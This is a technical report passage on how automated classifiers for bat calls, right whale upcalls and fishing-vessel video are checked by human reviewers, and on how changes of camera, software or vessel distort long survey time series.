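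Neither field study could determine how many of the labelled files were correct, so some of the high p-values may have been right. Irvine, Banner and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulations in *Statistical assessment on determining local presence of rare bat species* (2022). They found that the test typically gave the right answer less than 60% of the time when a rare species was present and more than 85% of the time when it was absent. A model that estimated the activity of all the species together did at least as well in both cases.

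The test can still be useful for other purposes. *Comparison of data handling techniques* (2026) found that filtering recordings with it improved predictions of northern long-eared bat activity in different habitats. A habitat model can still show the general pattern if filtering removes some quiet nights, but a survey for a construction project may depend on a single night.

### The March 2026 rule

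The Service's March 2026 guidelines give the p-value much less weight than earlier versions did. Previously, a p-value above 0.05 meant that the species was probably absent, and the developer needed no further surveys.

Under the 2026 guidelines, if the software labels even one file as a target species, surveyors must either assume that the species is present or have a specialist check the files by eye, using a plot of each call's pitch over time. This applies whether the p-value is high or low, so the p-value no longer affects what surveyors have to do, even though the 2019 approval criteria are based on it.

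The specialist starts with the files labelled as the target species. If the specialist cannot confirm any of them, they must also check that night's other high-pitched calls, including those the software could not identify. This should recover some bats the software labelled as the wrong species.

But if the software labels no files as the target species, nobody has to look at that night's recordings. The rule then depends entirely on the classifier's recall. Solick, Hopp and colleagues (2024) measured recall in *Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species*, using 1,120 bat recordings of known species and 380 recordings of other sounds.

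| Bat | Kaleidoscope recall | Kaleidoscope precision | SonoBat recall | SonoBat precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 19% | 5% | 41% | 27% |
| Northern long-eared | 52% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Little brown | 76% | 86% | 54% | 92% |
| Tricolored | 91% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Any *Myotis* species | 97% | 92% | 78% | 99% |

If a night has five Indiana bat files and Kaleidoscope has a 19% chance of recognizing each one, it has a 35% chance of missing all five. For northern long-eared bats, the chance of missing all five is about 3%. These figures assume the errors are independent. Additional nights make a complete miss less likely, but Solick and colleagues used clear, hand-picked recordings and expect lower accuracy in ordinary surveys.

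Under the new rule, misread calls can also keep a survey from missing Indiana bats. If Kaleidoscope labels one little brown bat as an Indiana bat, the developer has to assume that Indiana bats are present or pay for a check, which may find real ones. Such mislabeling will happen less often where little brown bats have declined.

Kaleidoscope could rarely identify an Indiana bat, but it classified 97% of *Myotis* calls as some *Myotis* species. Hopp and colleagues suggest that evidence of any *Myotis*, not just of a protected species, should trigger a check. This would miss fewer protected bats but require more checking wherever unprotected *Myotis* species are common.

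### Disagreement between approved programs

Two approved programs can give different results on the same recordings. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2019), Nocera, Ford and colleagues compared three approved programs on recordings from Fort Drum. The most detailed comparison was between Kaleidoscope and Echoclass, on more than 8,000 nights of recordings from 2003 to 2017. The counts below are nights on which the likelihood test reported each species, and the last column comes from the published rates of agreement.

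| Bat | Echoclass | Kaleidoscope | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 1,325 | 313 | 250 |
| Northern long-eared | 112 | 282 | 53 |

Echoclass reported Indiana bats on four times as many nights as Kaleidoscope did. The two programs agreed much more often that a species was absent than that it was present, but such agreement is likely when both rarely report the species. The comparison shows that a developer's choice of software could decide a survey's result, but it cannot show which program was right, because nobody knew which bats had made the calls. The 2026 guidelines limit this problem by requiring surveyors to name their software in advance and barring them from switching later.

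The two programs' agreement on individual files varied from year to year, from 0.25 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nocera and colleagues, who had expected a constant rate of disagreement, suggest that changes in the number and mix of calls may be responsible. If so, two programs that agreed closely before white-nose syndrome might not do so afterwards. The choice of program mattered less for broader questions, since identifications from all three programs and a trained biologist gave similar relationships between bat activity and habitat.

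The type of recording can also affect accuracy. Solick and colleagues tested BCID, another approved program, and it recognized only 9% of Indiana bat files and 1% of northern long-eared bat files. BCID accepts only a simplified format that older recorders produced directly. Most current recorders save the full sound, so the researchers had to convert their files first. They suspect BCID works much better on recordings from the older devices, and that the Service tested it on those. They urged the Service to reconsider its approval of BCID, especially for converted files. The 2026 guidelines still include instructions for converting recordings for BCID.

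### False reports in North Carolina

Software can also report protected bats where none live. For *Importance of Manually Vetting Acoustic Bat Call Files* (2024), Roby and Jordan put out nets and recorders for several nights in May 2023 at 12 sites in eastern North Carolina. The sites lie outside the known range of the northern long-eared bat, but the southeastern myotis, a similar but more common species, lives there.

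They caught 94 bats, none of them northern long-eared bats, but Kaleidoscope labelled 201 files as that species, and its likelihood test indicated the species was present at three of the 12 sites. A specialist checked all 201 files and confirmed none, identifying 136 as eastern red bats and 47 as southeastern myotis. The other 18 recordings were too poor to identify.

The results illustrate how the new rule raises the risk of a false report. Kaleidoscope labelled at least one file as a northern long-eared bat at every site. A developer who relied on the software alone would have had to treat three sites as occupied under the old rule and all 12 under the new one.

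The approval test mixes southeastern myotis calls with calls from 12 other species. In the field, southeastern myotis may make up a much larger share of the bats, and both they and red bats may fly near vegetation. A program that passes the test can still fail under those conditions.

### The costs of each error

If a survey misses a colony, the developer may cut down the trees where the bats roost. The Service treats a negative result as valid for at least five years, unless new information suggests otherwise, so there may be little reason to survey again. Nocera and colleagues warn that the harm could be considerable when a project permanently removes forest, as highways and energy projects often do.

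A false report of presence can cost a landowner money and delay work. More surveys of the same kind cannot reverse it, nor can failing to catch the species in nets. It can also affect neighbours, because the Service generally treats land within 1.5 miles of a northern long-eared or tricolored bat record as occupied, an area of about seven square miles. For Indiana bats, the distance is 2.5 miles and the area about 20 square miles.

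False reports can also harm wildlife by diverting money from places where the bats really live, or by preventing controlled burning and logging that would benefit bats or other species. Roby and Jordan add that false reports distort range maps and can lead regulators to think a species is more common than it is.

The Service reasonably prioritizes avoiding missed bats, because a developer can challenge a false report by having the files checked, while cleared forest takes decades to grow back. Hopp and colleagues expected checking to be manageable because software labels few files as rare species. In North Carolina, the specialist had to check 201 of the roughly 18,000 files that Kaleidoscope had assigned to a species. But under the guidelines, ruling out a species takes more work than confirming it, because the specialist must then also check the other high-pitched calls.

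Specialists also make mistakes, and some calls of little brown and Indiana bats are too similar for anyone to tell apart with confidence. The Service prefers that reviewers accept the software's label unless they can clearly explain why it is wrong, so doubtful calls will tend to count as protected bats.

To measure how often the software misses a species completely, specialists would have to review a random sample of nights with no labelled files. Surveyors must keep their original recordings for five years and provide them on request, so the Service could do this without new fieldwork.

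## Human checking of whale detectors and fishing-vessel cameras

Canada and the United States also have people check software that listens for endangered North Atlantic right whales. About 380 of the whales were alive at the start of 2024, according to the Federal Register (2026). The check has to be quick because fishing gear and ships are the main threats to the whales, and either may already be in a whale's path when it calls. In fisheries that put cameras on boats, by contrast, the skipper usually reports the catch first, and reviewers later compare part of the video with the report.

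### From a call to an analyst

The right whale's most recognizable call is the upcall, a short sound that rises from about 100 to 300 hertz. Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent near real-time passive acoustic monitoring for baleen whales*, describe a system that listens for it from moored buoys. The system also runs on gliders, small underwater vehicles that can survey an area for months.

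Software on the instrument turns the sound into a picture of pitch over time and traces each tone as a line, called a pitch track. It compares each track with a library of known calls and labels it. The buoy sends the tracks and labels to shore by satellite every two hours. The sound stays on the instrument until someone recovers it.

An analyst looks at the tracks in 15-minute periods and scores each species as "detected", "possibly detected" or "not detected". Humpback whales sometimes sing a rising note that resembles the right whale's upcall, so an upsweep in the middle of humpback song is weak evidence of a right whale. A few clear upsweeps on their own are good evidence. In a June 2023 glider record from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (2023), which developed the system, the analyst confirmed a right whale from two calls that the software had classified and a third that it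 had not. The analyst noted the calls' shapes and their isolation from other sounds. Baumgartner and colleagues found that this review took 30 to 45 minutes a day for each buoy.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed whales

Baumgartner and colleagues tested the system with a buoy off Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts. After they recovered the buoy, an analyst reviewed the stored sound from 4,606 periods in spring and summer 2015, and they compared the results with the original scores. The table compares their figures with those from a fully automatic version, which ran on gliders in the Gulf of Maine in late 2012 and reported a species when it had classified enough calls. "False" is the share of reported detections that were wrong, and "missed" is the share of periods with calls that the system scored as having none.

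| Whale | Automatic, false | Automatic, missed | With analyst, false | With analyst, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4% | 26% | 0% | 42% |
| Humpback | 23% | 62% | 0% | 61% |
| Fin | 0% | 27% | 0.1% | 27% |

The comparison is rough because the two tests took place in different waters with different background noise. For right whales, review seems to have removed the false alarms but increased the misses. When the results are counted by day, the analyst made no false reports and missed right whales on 7 of the 26 days when they called. On each of those seven days, the whales had called in fewer than one period in ten.

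The 42% figure excludes 73 periods that the analyst scored as "possibly detected". The stored sound showed that about 64 of them contained right whale calls. If only a "detected" score triggers an alert, those 64 are also misses, and the analyst confirmed only 87 of the 213 periods with calls, or 41%. Accepting the "possibly detected" periods would have raised that to 71% and added about five false detections. Baumgartner and colleagues chose the strict rule because a false alarm can stop construction or slow ships. They acknowledge an equally good case for protecting whales first, and describe the choice as one of policy.

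No scoring rule would have recovered the other 62 periods. In about two-thirds of them, the whale called after the buoy had used up its data allowance for the hour. In others, the calls were too faint to trace properly, or another sound interfered. The analyst entered the wrong score by mistake in only 1.5% of the missed periods.

The system's recall is roughly the product of two shares:

recall = (share of calling periods with recognizable tracks sent to shore) × (share of those the analyst accepts)

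Recall here is about 41%, because the software detects about 71% of real cases and the analyst confirms about 58% of those. Even a perfect analyst could raise recall only to 71%. False alarms remain only if the software flags them and the analyst accepts them, so a careful analyst can remove nearly all of them.

### Limits on what analysts see

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's (2026) page for one of these instruments in February 2026 lists the limits that determine the first share. The instrument sends at most 8 kilobytes of pitch tracks an hour and reports only calls at least 11 decibels louder than the background. It assigns a call to a species only if the call's measurements are close enough to the library's average for that call type. During its year at sea, the Massachusetts buoy traced 7.4 million sounds and sent 20% of them.

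Each limit could let a change in the sea alter what the instrument reports while the analyst's page still looks normal. If ship traffic raised the background noise by 3 decibels, a call that had been 12 decibels above it would be only 9 above, and the instrument would no longer report it. If humpbacks became more common, their songs would use up more of the hourly allowance, and the analyst would see fewer right whale calls even if the right whales called as often as before.

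*Acoustic detection range of right whale upcalls* compared detections from a buoy and a glider with 541 calls that a separate set of hydrophones had located. The chance of detection depended on distance, noise, instrument depth, the calling rate and the rules for review. Recall measured in one place and season may therefore be wrong for another.

The Massachusetts test may also have understated the misses. Baumgartner and colleagues checked only periods for which the buoy had sent at least 3.75 minutes of tracks. This left out the periods in which the allowance ran out soonest.

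### Missed whales in the Gulf of St. Lawrence

Transport Canada uses glider detections of right whales to slow ships in the Gulf of St. Lawrence. *Using passive acoustic monitoring from gliders for near real-time detection* (Whoriskey, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 season. One glider spent 134 days at sea, mostly patrolling between the inbound and outbound shipping lanes, and surfaced about every four hours to send its data. To confirm a whale, analysts needed at least three upcalls within 15 minutes, including at least one that the software had classified as a right whale's.

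Analysts confirmed right whales on one day, 22 July, and Transport Canada imposed a 10-knot speed limit for 15 days. When the researchers later reviewed the stored audio, they found right whales on eight days. Analysts had scored six of the seven missed days as "possible" and one as having no whales. Four of the missed days fell within an eight-day period in mid-August, when ships were travelling at normal speed.

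Whoriskey and colleagues report a false negative rate of 5%. They divided the seven missed days by the 133 days without a confirmed detection, but most of those days had no whales to miss. Dividing by the eight days with whales gives 88%. The table shows rates calculated this second way for earlier seasons, using the numbers in their report.

| Season | Days with whales in stored sound | Confirmed at the time | Published false negative rate | Share of whale days missed |
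|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 7 | 2% | 13% |
| 2021 | 18 | 13 | 5% | 28% |
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 5% | 88% |

The published rate was the same in 2021 and 2022, although the share of whale days missed tripled. Whoriskey and colleagues considered their 5% consistent with the 17.9% from an earlier glider test, but the 17.9% is a share of whale days, so it should be compared with the 88%.

Eight days are too few to establish how much recall fell, especially since several of the missed days were close together. Recall could also have fallen without any change in the software. The researchers think the whales had moved to different feeding areas, and whales further from the glider would have sounded fainter. The two checks also used different standards. Three calls spread over a day counted as a whale in the stored sound but could not trigger a real-time alert. Whatever the cause, a manager who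 followed only the published rate would not have noticed the change.

Acting on every "possible" day in 2022 would have caught seven of the eight whale days instead of one. It would also have triggered alerts on six days when the stored recordings contained fewer than three calls, though a whale may have called once or twice on some of those days.

The strict rule did not always prevent false alarms, either. In 2021, the stored sound failed to support one of the 14 confirmed days in the shipping lanes and one of the two in Cabot Strait, the passage between Newfoundland and Cape Breton.

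Cabot Strait also shows the limits of checking detections against stored sound. Whales entering the Gulf almost certainly pass through it, yet a second glider produced no confirmed detections there in 115 days in 2022. Its stored sound contained one or two upcalls on 14 of those days and never three or more. The report's method gave a false negative rate of 0%. The researchers found little evidence in the noise levels that ships were to blame, so they suspect that migrating whales rarely call. They advised Transport Canada to concentrate its gliders on the shipping lanes.

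### Closures and speed limits in Canada

A confirmed call can also close fishing grounds. Under Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 Fisheries management measures to protect North Atlantic Right Whales* (2026), one whale seen or heard closes its grid square and up to eight surrounding squares to lobster pots, crab traps and other unattended gear. The closure lasts 15 days, and crews get at least 48 hours' notice to remove their gear. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 fishery management measures* gives the closed area as about 2,000 square kilometres. Closures in shallow water are smaller and shorter.

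Before 1 June, a second detection between days 9 and 15 extends the closure by 15 days. From 1 June, such a detection closes the squares in the Gulf until 15 November. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's notice of 1 June 2026, *North Atlantic Right Whale* (2026), lists nine squares closed for the season.

These rules explain why Canada wants almost no false alarms. Suppose an automatic detector wrongly reported a right whale in one 15-minute period in a thousand. A day has 96 such periods, so the detector would raise a false alarm on about 9% of days. Over the seven days that decide whether a closure lasts all season, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 49%.

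A failing detector cannot reopen the fishing grounds by itself, because the department also requires two flights without a sighting. If bad weather prevents the flights, the squares stay closed. Aerial observers can also miss whales, but not because of a broken hydrophone or a noisy ship.

The 2022 rules for ships gave less protection against such a failure. Transport Canada could impose a speed limit if a whale was detected or if nobody surveyed the zone within a set time (seven days in summer). A complete pass by the glider counted as a survey, so a glider whose hydrophone had lost sensitivity could have completed every pass and reported no whales while ships kept to their normal speed. Flights over the same lanes provided a second check, and one found whales in June on a day when the glider's data showed only a possible detection.

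### Slow Zones in the United States

A detected call has weaker consequences in the US system. In a Right Whale Slow Zone, NOAA asks mariners to avoid the area or keep to 10 knots for 15 days, but compliance is voluntary, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Vessel Strikes to North Atlantic Right Whales*. NOAA Fisheries' *Dynamic Management Areas (DMAs) and Right Whale Slow Zones Declared During 2022* (2023) lists 77 zones for 2022, 47 triggered by calls and 30 by sightings.

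Mandatory seasonal speed limits require most vessels of 65 feet (20 metres) or longer to travel at 10 knots or less in designated areas, whether or not anyone has detected a whale.

A buoy off Savannah, Georgia, listened for two years before it detected a right whale, according to GPB News' *Listen* (2026). It lies outside the mandatory area, so ships there can ignore an alert. The Current's *Trump administration's plan to relax right whale protections raises concerns* (2026) reports two detections in January 2026, and NOAA Fisheries' *New Right Whale Slow Zone* (2026) lists a Slow Zone off Savannah from 31 January to 15 February. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Savannah Buoy* names five analysts at the University of South Carolina and shows a table of their daily reviews.

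Whales may have passed during the two years of silence. Right whales give birth off the southeastern states, and researchers told The Current that mothers tend to stay quiet around their calves to avoid attracting predators. Silence was better evidence of absence off Massachusetts, where Baumgartner and colleagues compared their buoy's detections with sightings from survey flights within 40 kilometres of it. On 13 of the 14 days when observers saw right whales, the buoy had detected them in the previous 48 hours. It had also done so on 3 of the 22 days when observers saw none.

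### The proposal to replace seasonal limits

In March 2026, the National Marine Fisheries Service, the part of NOAA that manages fisheries, said it was considering replacing the seasonal limits. Its Federal Register notice is an early request for information and does not yet propose a rule. The agency asked about speed zones that depend on whale detections and about technology that could trigger "automated, real-time" notices. The comment period ended on 2 June, and the agency received more than 135,000 comments.

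The notice refers to a technology assessment that the research organization MITRE wrote for NOAA. The assessment, *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) for North Atlantic Right Whale Detection* (Kirsch, Weber and Adams, 2025), rates each method from 1 (basic research) to 9 (routine use).

| Method | Detecting whales | Guiding a single ship | Managing a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time listening | 9 | 3 | 9 |
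| Survey flights with observers | 9 | – | 9 |
| Thermal cameras | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Satellite images | 4 | – | 3 |

A rating of 9 means that agencies use the method routinely and that it performs as expected. It does not mean that recall is high, because hydrophones are not expected to detect silent whales. Kirsch and colleagues say that mothers with calves in the southeast call extremely rarely. They also note that human checking is common in real-time listening. Automatic thermal detectors often mistake birds, small boats and waves for whales, so people usually have to check their detections too.

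A seasonal speed limit protects whales even if they never call. If detections replaced it, protection would depend on the detector's recall, and if recall fell, more ships would pass whales at full speed. The risk would be lower where whales gather to feed, because each notice lasts 15 days and the system needs to detect a group only occasionally. If it misses 27% of days with calls and the misses are independent, it has only a 2% chance of missing whales that call on three different days. It may have no chance of detecting a mother and calf that swim quietly past Georgia.

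Fully automatic notices would go out sooner, since analysts in the Massachusetts test reviewed the data once a day, and might miss fewer whales. But NOAA would have to accept more false alarms, and mariners may pay less attention to notices if many are wrong.

### Comparing fishing logbooks with video

Electronic monitoring can work without anyone watching most of the video, as it does on British Columbia's groundfish boats. *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) describes the system that the province's hook-and-line and trap fisheries adopted in April 2006. Cameras film every haul at the side of the boat, and sensors record when and where the winch runs. Crews must keep all rockfish, and inspectors count and weigh the whole catch on shore.

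The checks start with the skipper's logbook. Stebbins (2011), in slides from the company that ran the monitoring, describes three tests that compare the logbook in turn with the catch on shore, the video and the sensor records. Each test ends in one of three ratings: meets the standard, needs improvement or not acceptable.

Reviewers check about 10% of the logbook material. If that sample passes, the whole logbook becomes the official catch record, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program*. If it fails, the department may order a review of all the video at the skipper's expense. Environmental Defense Fund's *Catch Shares & Monitoring Systems* (2011) explains that the count on shore also contributes to a rating that helps determine how much video reviewers watch.

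Stebbins put the cost of the audit at about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Full review would have cost about $500 a day, and human observers on board about $800.

Reviewing a small sample of hauls can miss misreporting. Suppose a boat makes 20 hauls on a trip and the skipper misreports five of them. If reviewers pick two hauls at random, they have a 45% chance of seeing at least one misreported haul. If they pick four, the chance is 72%. The audit works partly because a skipper who misreports on every trip will probably be caught within a season and may then have to pay for a full review.

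The calculation assumes random selection. *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates*, a thesis on the British Columbia programme, identifies non-random sampling as one of the programme's weaknesses, but finds the sample representative and the catch data good for most of the species it examines. It also raises doubts about the reviewers' data. These doubts matter because the audit treats the video review as the standard.

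Other programmes review different shares. Australia set a minimum of 10% when it introduced cameras in several federal fisheries in 2015. A 2015 plan for New England groundfish boats assumed that reviewers would watch 20% of the hauls on every trip, and at least one. If their count of discarded fish matched the logbook, the agency would accept the skipper's figures for the whole trip.

The European Union's 2023 revision of its fisheries control regulation makes cameras compulsory from January 2028 on boats of 18 metres or longer that are at high risk of breaking the landing obligation. This obligation requires crews to bring ashore most fish subject to catch limits. The cameras are mainly meant to detect illegal discarding, which inspectors on shore cannot see.

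### Software that selects or counts the catch

In these audits, software could either choose which parts of the video people watch or count the fish itself.

Using software to select footage for review has the same weakness as the whale detector, because reviewers never see the discards that the software missed. If a crew began sorting its catch at the other rail, the software could miss nearly all the discards, and the boat would appear to have stopped discarding.

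Checking the software's fish count against the logbook can fail because both can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a crew discards 100 fish and the software finds 80. An honest skipper's entry of 100 would look 25% too high. If water on the lens reduced the software's count to 60, a skipper who had logged only 60 fish would match it and pass, while the honest one might have to pay for a full review.

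Every picture from a given fishing boat shows the same deck, rail and lighting, so randomly splitting the pictures into training and test sets could overstate the software's accuracy, as it could with camera traps. An agency therefore needs tests on boats that supplied no training images. It also needs separate results for discarded fish, which crews may throw back before the camera has a clear view.

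Random human review can catch such failures if it continues after the software is in use. Suppose a boat makes 200 hauls in a season and discards ten fish of a common species on each. Reviewers who watched 20 random hauls would expect to see 200 discards. Software with a recall of 80% would find about 160 of them. If recall fell to 60%, it would find about 120, and a difference that large would almost certainly not be chance if the errors are independent. But if the boat discarded only five fish of a protected species all season, the same sample would probably contain none. To detect a failure for that species, the agency would have to combine data from several boats or review many more hauls.

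In British Columbia, crews must keep all rockfish, so an agency could also check the software without extra video by comparing its rockfish count with the count on shore for every boat and trip. If the gap suddenly widened on one boat, the agency would first check that boat's camera or deck layout. In a 2002 trial on the province's halibut boats, overall catch estimates from video and from observers on board agreed within 2%, so a larger gap would be worth investigating.

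### What an auditor would need

An auditor looking for an unnoticed change in conditions needs the original recordings, because the software's output doesn't show what it missed. The Canadian gliders store their sound, and without it nobody would have known about the seven missed days in 2022. The Massachusetts buoy stored only 30 minutes of sound per hour. In British Columbia, a full review after a failed audit is possible only because the system films every haul and someone keeps the video.

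The auditor also has to search those recordings independently of the software. Baumgartner and colleagues had an analyst go through whole periods by eye and ear. Whoriskey and colleagues used a desktop version of the glider's detection software to point the analyst to possible calls. This is faster, but it would not point the analyst to a call too faint for both versions to detect. An auditor could check for such calls by also reviewing a random sample of periods in which neither version found anything, as described earlier for rejected clips.

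Software versions and settings need to stay fixed, as the US bat rules require, or the agency needs a record of each change. For the whale system, these settings include the call library, the loudness limit and the hourly data allowance. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution prints several of these limits below the results, so readers can see which ones applied. An auditor could also run the old and new settings on the same stored recordings and measure the difference.

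Reviewers' scoring can also change over time. In one test, three analysts scored the same glider data twice, a year apart. For right whales, they agreed with one another and with their own earlier scores more than 95% of the time. But the most experienced analyst found no right whales in the data, so the test showed only that they agreed when the species was absent.

Finally, the results have to be broken down by boat or site and by season, and error rates have to use the right denominator. British Columbia's audit rates each skipper's logbook separately. The Canadian glider report gives separate results for its two areas and three seasons, so anyone can recalculate the share of whale days missed.

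In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and provide human oversight. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. A whale detector may not meet that definition if it is used only for voluntary Slow Zones and an analyst confirms its detections. It would be more likely to count as high-impact if its detections triggered mandatory speed limits without an analyst's review. NOAA would then have to monitor its performance in use.

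## What happens to long time series when the method changes

An agency usually knows when it has bought new cameras or updated its software, but it can still mistake the effect on its counts for a change in the population. A new method changes q, the constant that links an index to population size. If a wider lens shows 30% more fish, the index rises by 30% that year and stays higher, as it would if the stock had grown.

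A software change can cause a similar step even if the equipment stays the same. Raising the confidence threshold sharply cut the count in NOAA's test of fish-counting software, and a new version of a classifier can also have a large effect. CoralNet, a program that labels points on photographs of the seabed, agreed with people on 62% of coral points in its first version and 80% in the version released in late 2016, according to *Leveraging Automated Image Analysis Tools to Transform Our Capacity to Assess Status* (2019). If neither version made false detections, updating the software would raise measured coral cover by 29% without any new coral. Changing the people who label the images can also shift the estimate, since even experienced analysts tend to differ by about one percentage point on coral cover at a site.

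In acoustic surveys, the software's accuracy can depend on the recorder. The bat-call program BCID, for example, may work much better on files from older recorders than on converted files from modern ones. If so, a survey that replaced its older recorders with modern ones but kept BCID would appear to lose most of its Indiana bats.

### Running both methods side by side

Suppose an agency runs an overlap study by mounting an old and a new camera on the same frame at 50 reefs. If the old camera records 300 fish in total and the new one 450, the conversion factor is

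c = (total from new camera) / (total from old camera) = 450 / 300 = 1.5

Multiplying the old counts by 1.5 puts the whole series on the new camera's scale. Suppose the old camera averaged 8.0 fish per video in its last year and the new one averaged 10.2 in its first. The raw index rises by 28%, but after conversion the earlier figure becomes 12.0 and the index falls by 15%.

The factor is only an estimate, because a different 50 reefs would have given a slightly different one. To measure this uncertainty, the agency can use a bootstrap. It draws 50 reefs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, recalculates the factor, and does this a thousand times. The spread of the results gives the factor's standard error. The standard error of the change between the two years is then roughly

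s = √(s_old² + s_new² + s_c²)

where each term is a standard error as a share of the estimate. If each year's index has an error of 5% and the factor has an error of 10%, the total is about 12%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 33% decline to an 8% increase. If the agency ignored the uncertainty in the factor, the interval would run from a 26% decline to a 2% decline, and it would wrongly conclude that the stock had definitely fallen.

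More years of surveys do not solve this problem, because the same factor applies to every year before the change. If the agency compared ten-year averages from before and after, the total error would still be about 10%. Halving the factor's error would take about four times as many paired sites.

### Camera changes off the Atlantic coast

The Southeast Reef Fish Survey, which runs from North Carolina to Florida, used this method when it replaced its Canon video cameras with smaller, wider-angle GoPros in 2015. Bacheler, Shertzer and colleagues (2023) describe the overlap in *Calibration of fish counts in video surveys*. In 2014, staff mounted a Canon and a GoPro side by side on each of 143 baited fish traps. Two cameras failed, leaving 141 pairs of videos. The researchers fully analysed 54 pairs that had enough fish of the species they most wanted to compare, counting fish at the same 41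 moments in both videos.

On average, the Canon cameras recorded 43% fewer fish than the GoPros, but the difference varied widely between species. The table shows the slope of a line relating the Canon count to the GoPro count. A slope of 0.6 means that the Canon count rose by 0.6 for each additional fish in the GoPro count.

| Species | Slope |
|---|---|
| Hogfish | 0.98 |
| Red grouper | 0.76 |
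| Greater amberjack | 0.72 |
| Scamp | 0.62 |
| Gag | 0.30 |
| Black sea bass | 0.29 |
| All 16 species together | 0.57 |

Black sea bass come to the bait but stay near the bottom and close to the trap, where they were often out of the Canon cameras' view. If the agency had used the overall slope of 0.57 for every species, its black sea bass index would have roughly doubled at the camera change, and its hogfish index would have dropped by about 40%. Some of the variation between species may be due to chance, because hogfish appeared in only eight pairs and red grouper in only four.

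Using a related species' factor helped in some cases. Three species of jack had similar slopes, but gag and scamp, two groupers that the study places in the same genus, did not. Collecting enough data for a rare species can be impractical. Red grouper appear in about 1.4% of the survey's videos, so the researchers would have needed about 1,429 pairs to find the species in 20 of them.

The scamp index rose between 2014 and 2015 and fell in every other interval, even after the researchers adjusted for conditions such as depth and water clarity. Applying the conversion factor removed the rise, which suggests that the new camera caused it.

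Bacheler, Cheshire and Shertzer (2025) apply a similar factor to red snapper in *Standardized video counts of southeast US Atlantic red snapper*, a stock-assessment paper they updated in June 2026. They multiply the index for 2011 to 2014 by 1.644 and exclude 2010, partly because the survey used a different camera that year. The factor's standard error is 0.013, less than 1% of its value, compared with errors of 10% to 19% in the yearly index. They include the factor's uncertainty in the bootstrap, but it adds almost nothing to the total uncertainty. The factor's uncertainty may be understated because they removed two outlying pairs before calculating it.

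Even after conversion, the red snapper index more than doubles between 2014 and 2015, from 0.46 to 0.97. Without the conversion factor, it would have risen about 3.5-fold. The rise may be real, since the stock was growing, but it happened in the year the camera changed. The overlap study used a GoPro Hero 3+, while the assessment paper lists the Hero 4 and Hero 9 as the counting cameras since 2015 and applies no separate factor for them. If these later models show more fish than the Hero 3+, part of the increase could come from the equipment.

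### From the Albatross IV to the Henry B. Bigelow

Fisheries agencies faced the same problem with nets long before they used classifiers. NOAA's trawl surveys off the northeastern United States had run for nearly half a century when the research vessel Henry B. Bigelow replaced the Albatross IV in 2009. The net and procedures changed at the same time, so the conversion factors between old and new catches had to cover all three changes together.

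Miller, Das and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of Albatross IV to Henry B. Bigelow Calibration Factors*, used tows that both vessels made at 636 stations in 2008. For most species, they estimated the probability p that a fish caught by either vessel was caught by the Bigelow, which gives a conversion factor of p/(1 − p). Their model let p vary between stations, because the Bigelow's share of the catch varied too much for a constant p to fit most species. For some species, they instead divided the Bigelow's total catch by the Albatross's.

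The factors below are the number of fish or squid the Bigelow caught for each one the Albatross caught, with standard errors.

| Species | Spring | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Spiny dogfish | 1.20 ± 0.08 | 1.20 ± 0.10 |
| Summer flounder | 3.23 ± 0.32 | 2.41 ± 0.26 |
| Silver hake | 6.28 ± 0.52 | 4.35 ± 0.29 |
| Little skate | 3.08 ± 0.33 | 9.85 ± 1.02 |
| Longfin squid | 2.03 ± 0.25 | 0.84 ± 0.11 |

Without conversion of the counts, silver hake would have seemed to increase more than sixfold in the first spring survey. The conversion factors for little skate and longfin squid were calculated differently in each season, which may explain part of the seasonal difference for those two species.

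For Atlantic cod, the factor was 1.99, with a standard error of about 10%. An error in the factor could therefore produce an apparent change in cod of up to about 19% between the last Albatross survey and the first Bigelow one, even if both surveys were otherwise perfect.

Cod also show why a single factor can become inaccurate when the sizes of the fish change. The Bigelow caught twice as many cod but only 1.58 times the weight, because its cod were smaller on average. For many species, the difference between the vessels seems to depend on fish size. If a good breeding year produced many young cod, a single factor could overstate the increase. Miller and colleagues therefore recommended more work on factors that vary with length, and *Albatross-Bigelow survey data calibration for American lobsters* (2012) later estimated such factors for lobsters.

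An independent panel reviewed the methods in August 2009 to find any problems before scientists used the factors in stock assessments (*Chair's Consensus Report*, 2009). The panel advised against estimating a factor for any species that both vessels had caught at fewer than 30 stations. Of the more than 300 species or groups of species the two vessels had caught, only 47 species met that standard. Miller and colleagues pointed out that the rule is imperfect. For example, 25 stations with more than 1,000 fish each can provide more information than 35 stations with ten or fewer.

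### Successive cameras in the Gulf

*SEAMAP Reef Fish Video Survey* (Campbell, Rademacher and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Gulf reef-fish survey used one Sony camcorder from 2002 to 2005, another in 2006 and 2007, and a stereo system from 2008. In 2008, the people reading the videos also stopped recording when each fish entered and left the view and began recording only the moment with the most fish of each species. Both procedures produce MaxN, but any effect of the new procedure would coincide with the effect of the new camera.

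The survey then tested its current Sphere-Cam system in 2017 and 2018 and retired the stereo system after 2018. A full set of cameras now covers up to 360 degrees, up from as little as 73, but each camera has always covered between 73 and 86 degrees. Campbell and colleagues explain that staff read video from only one randomly chosen camera at each site. The wider coverage should therefore have had little effect as long as staff kept doing this.

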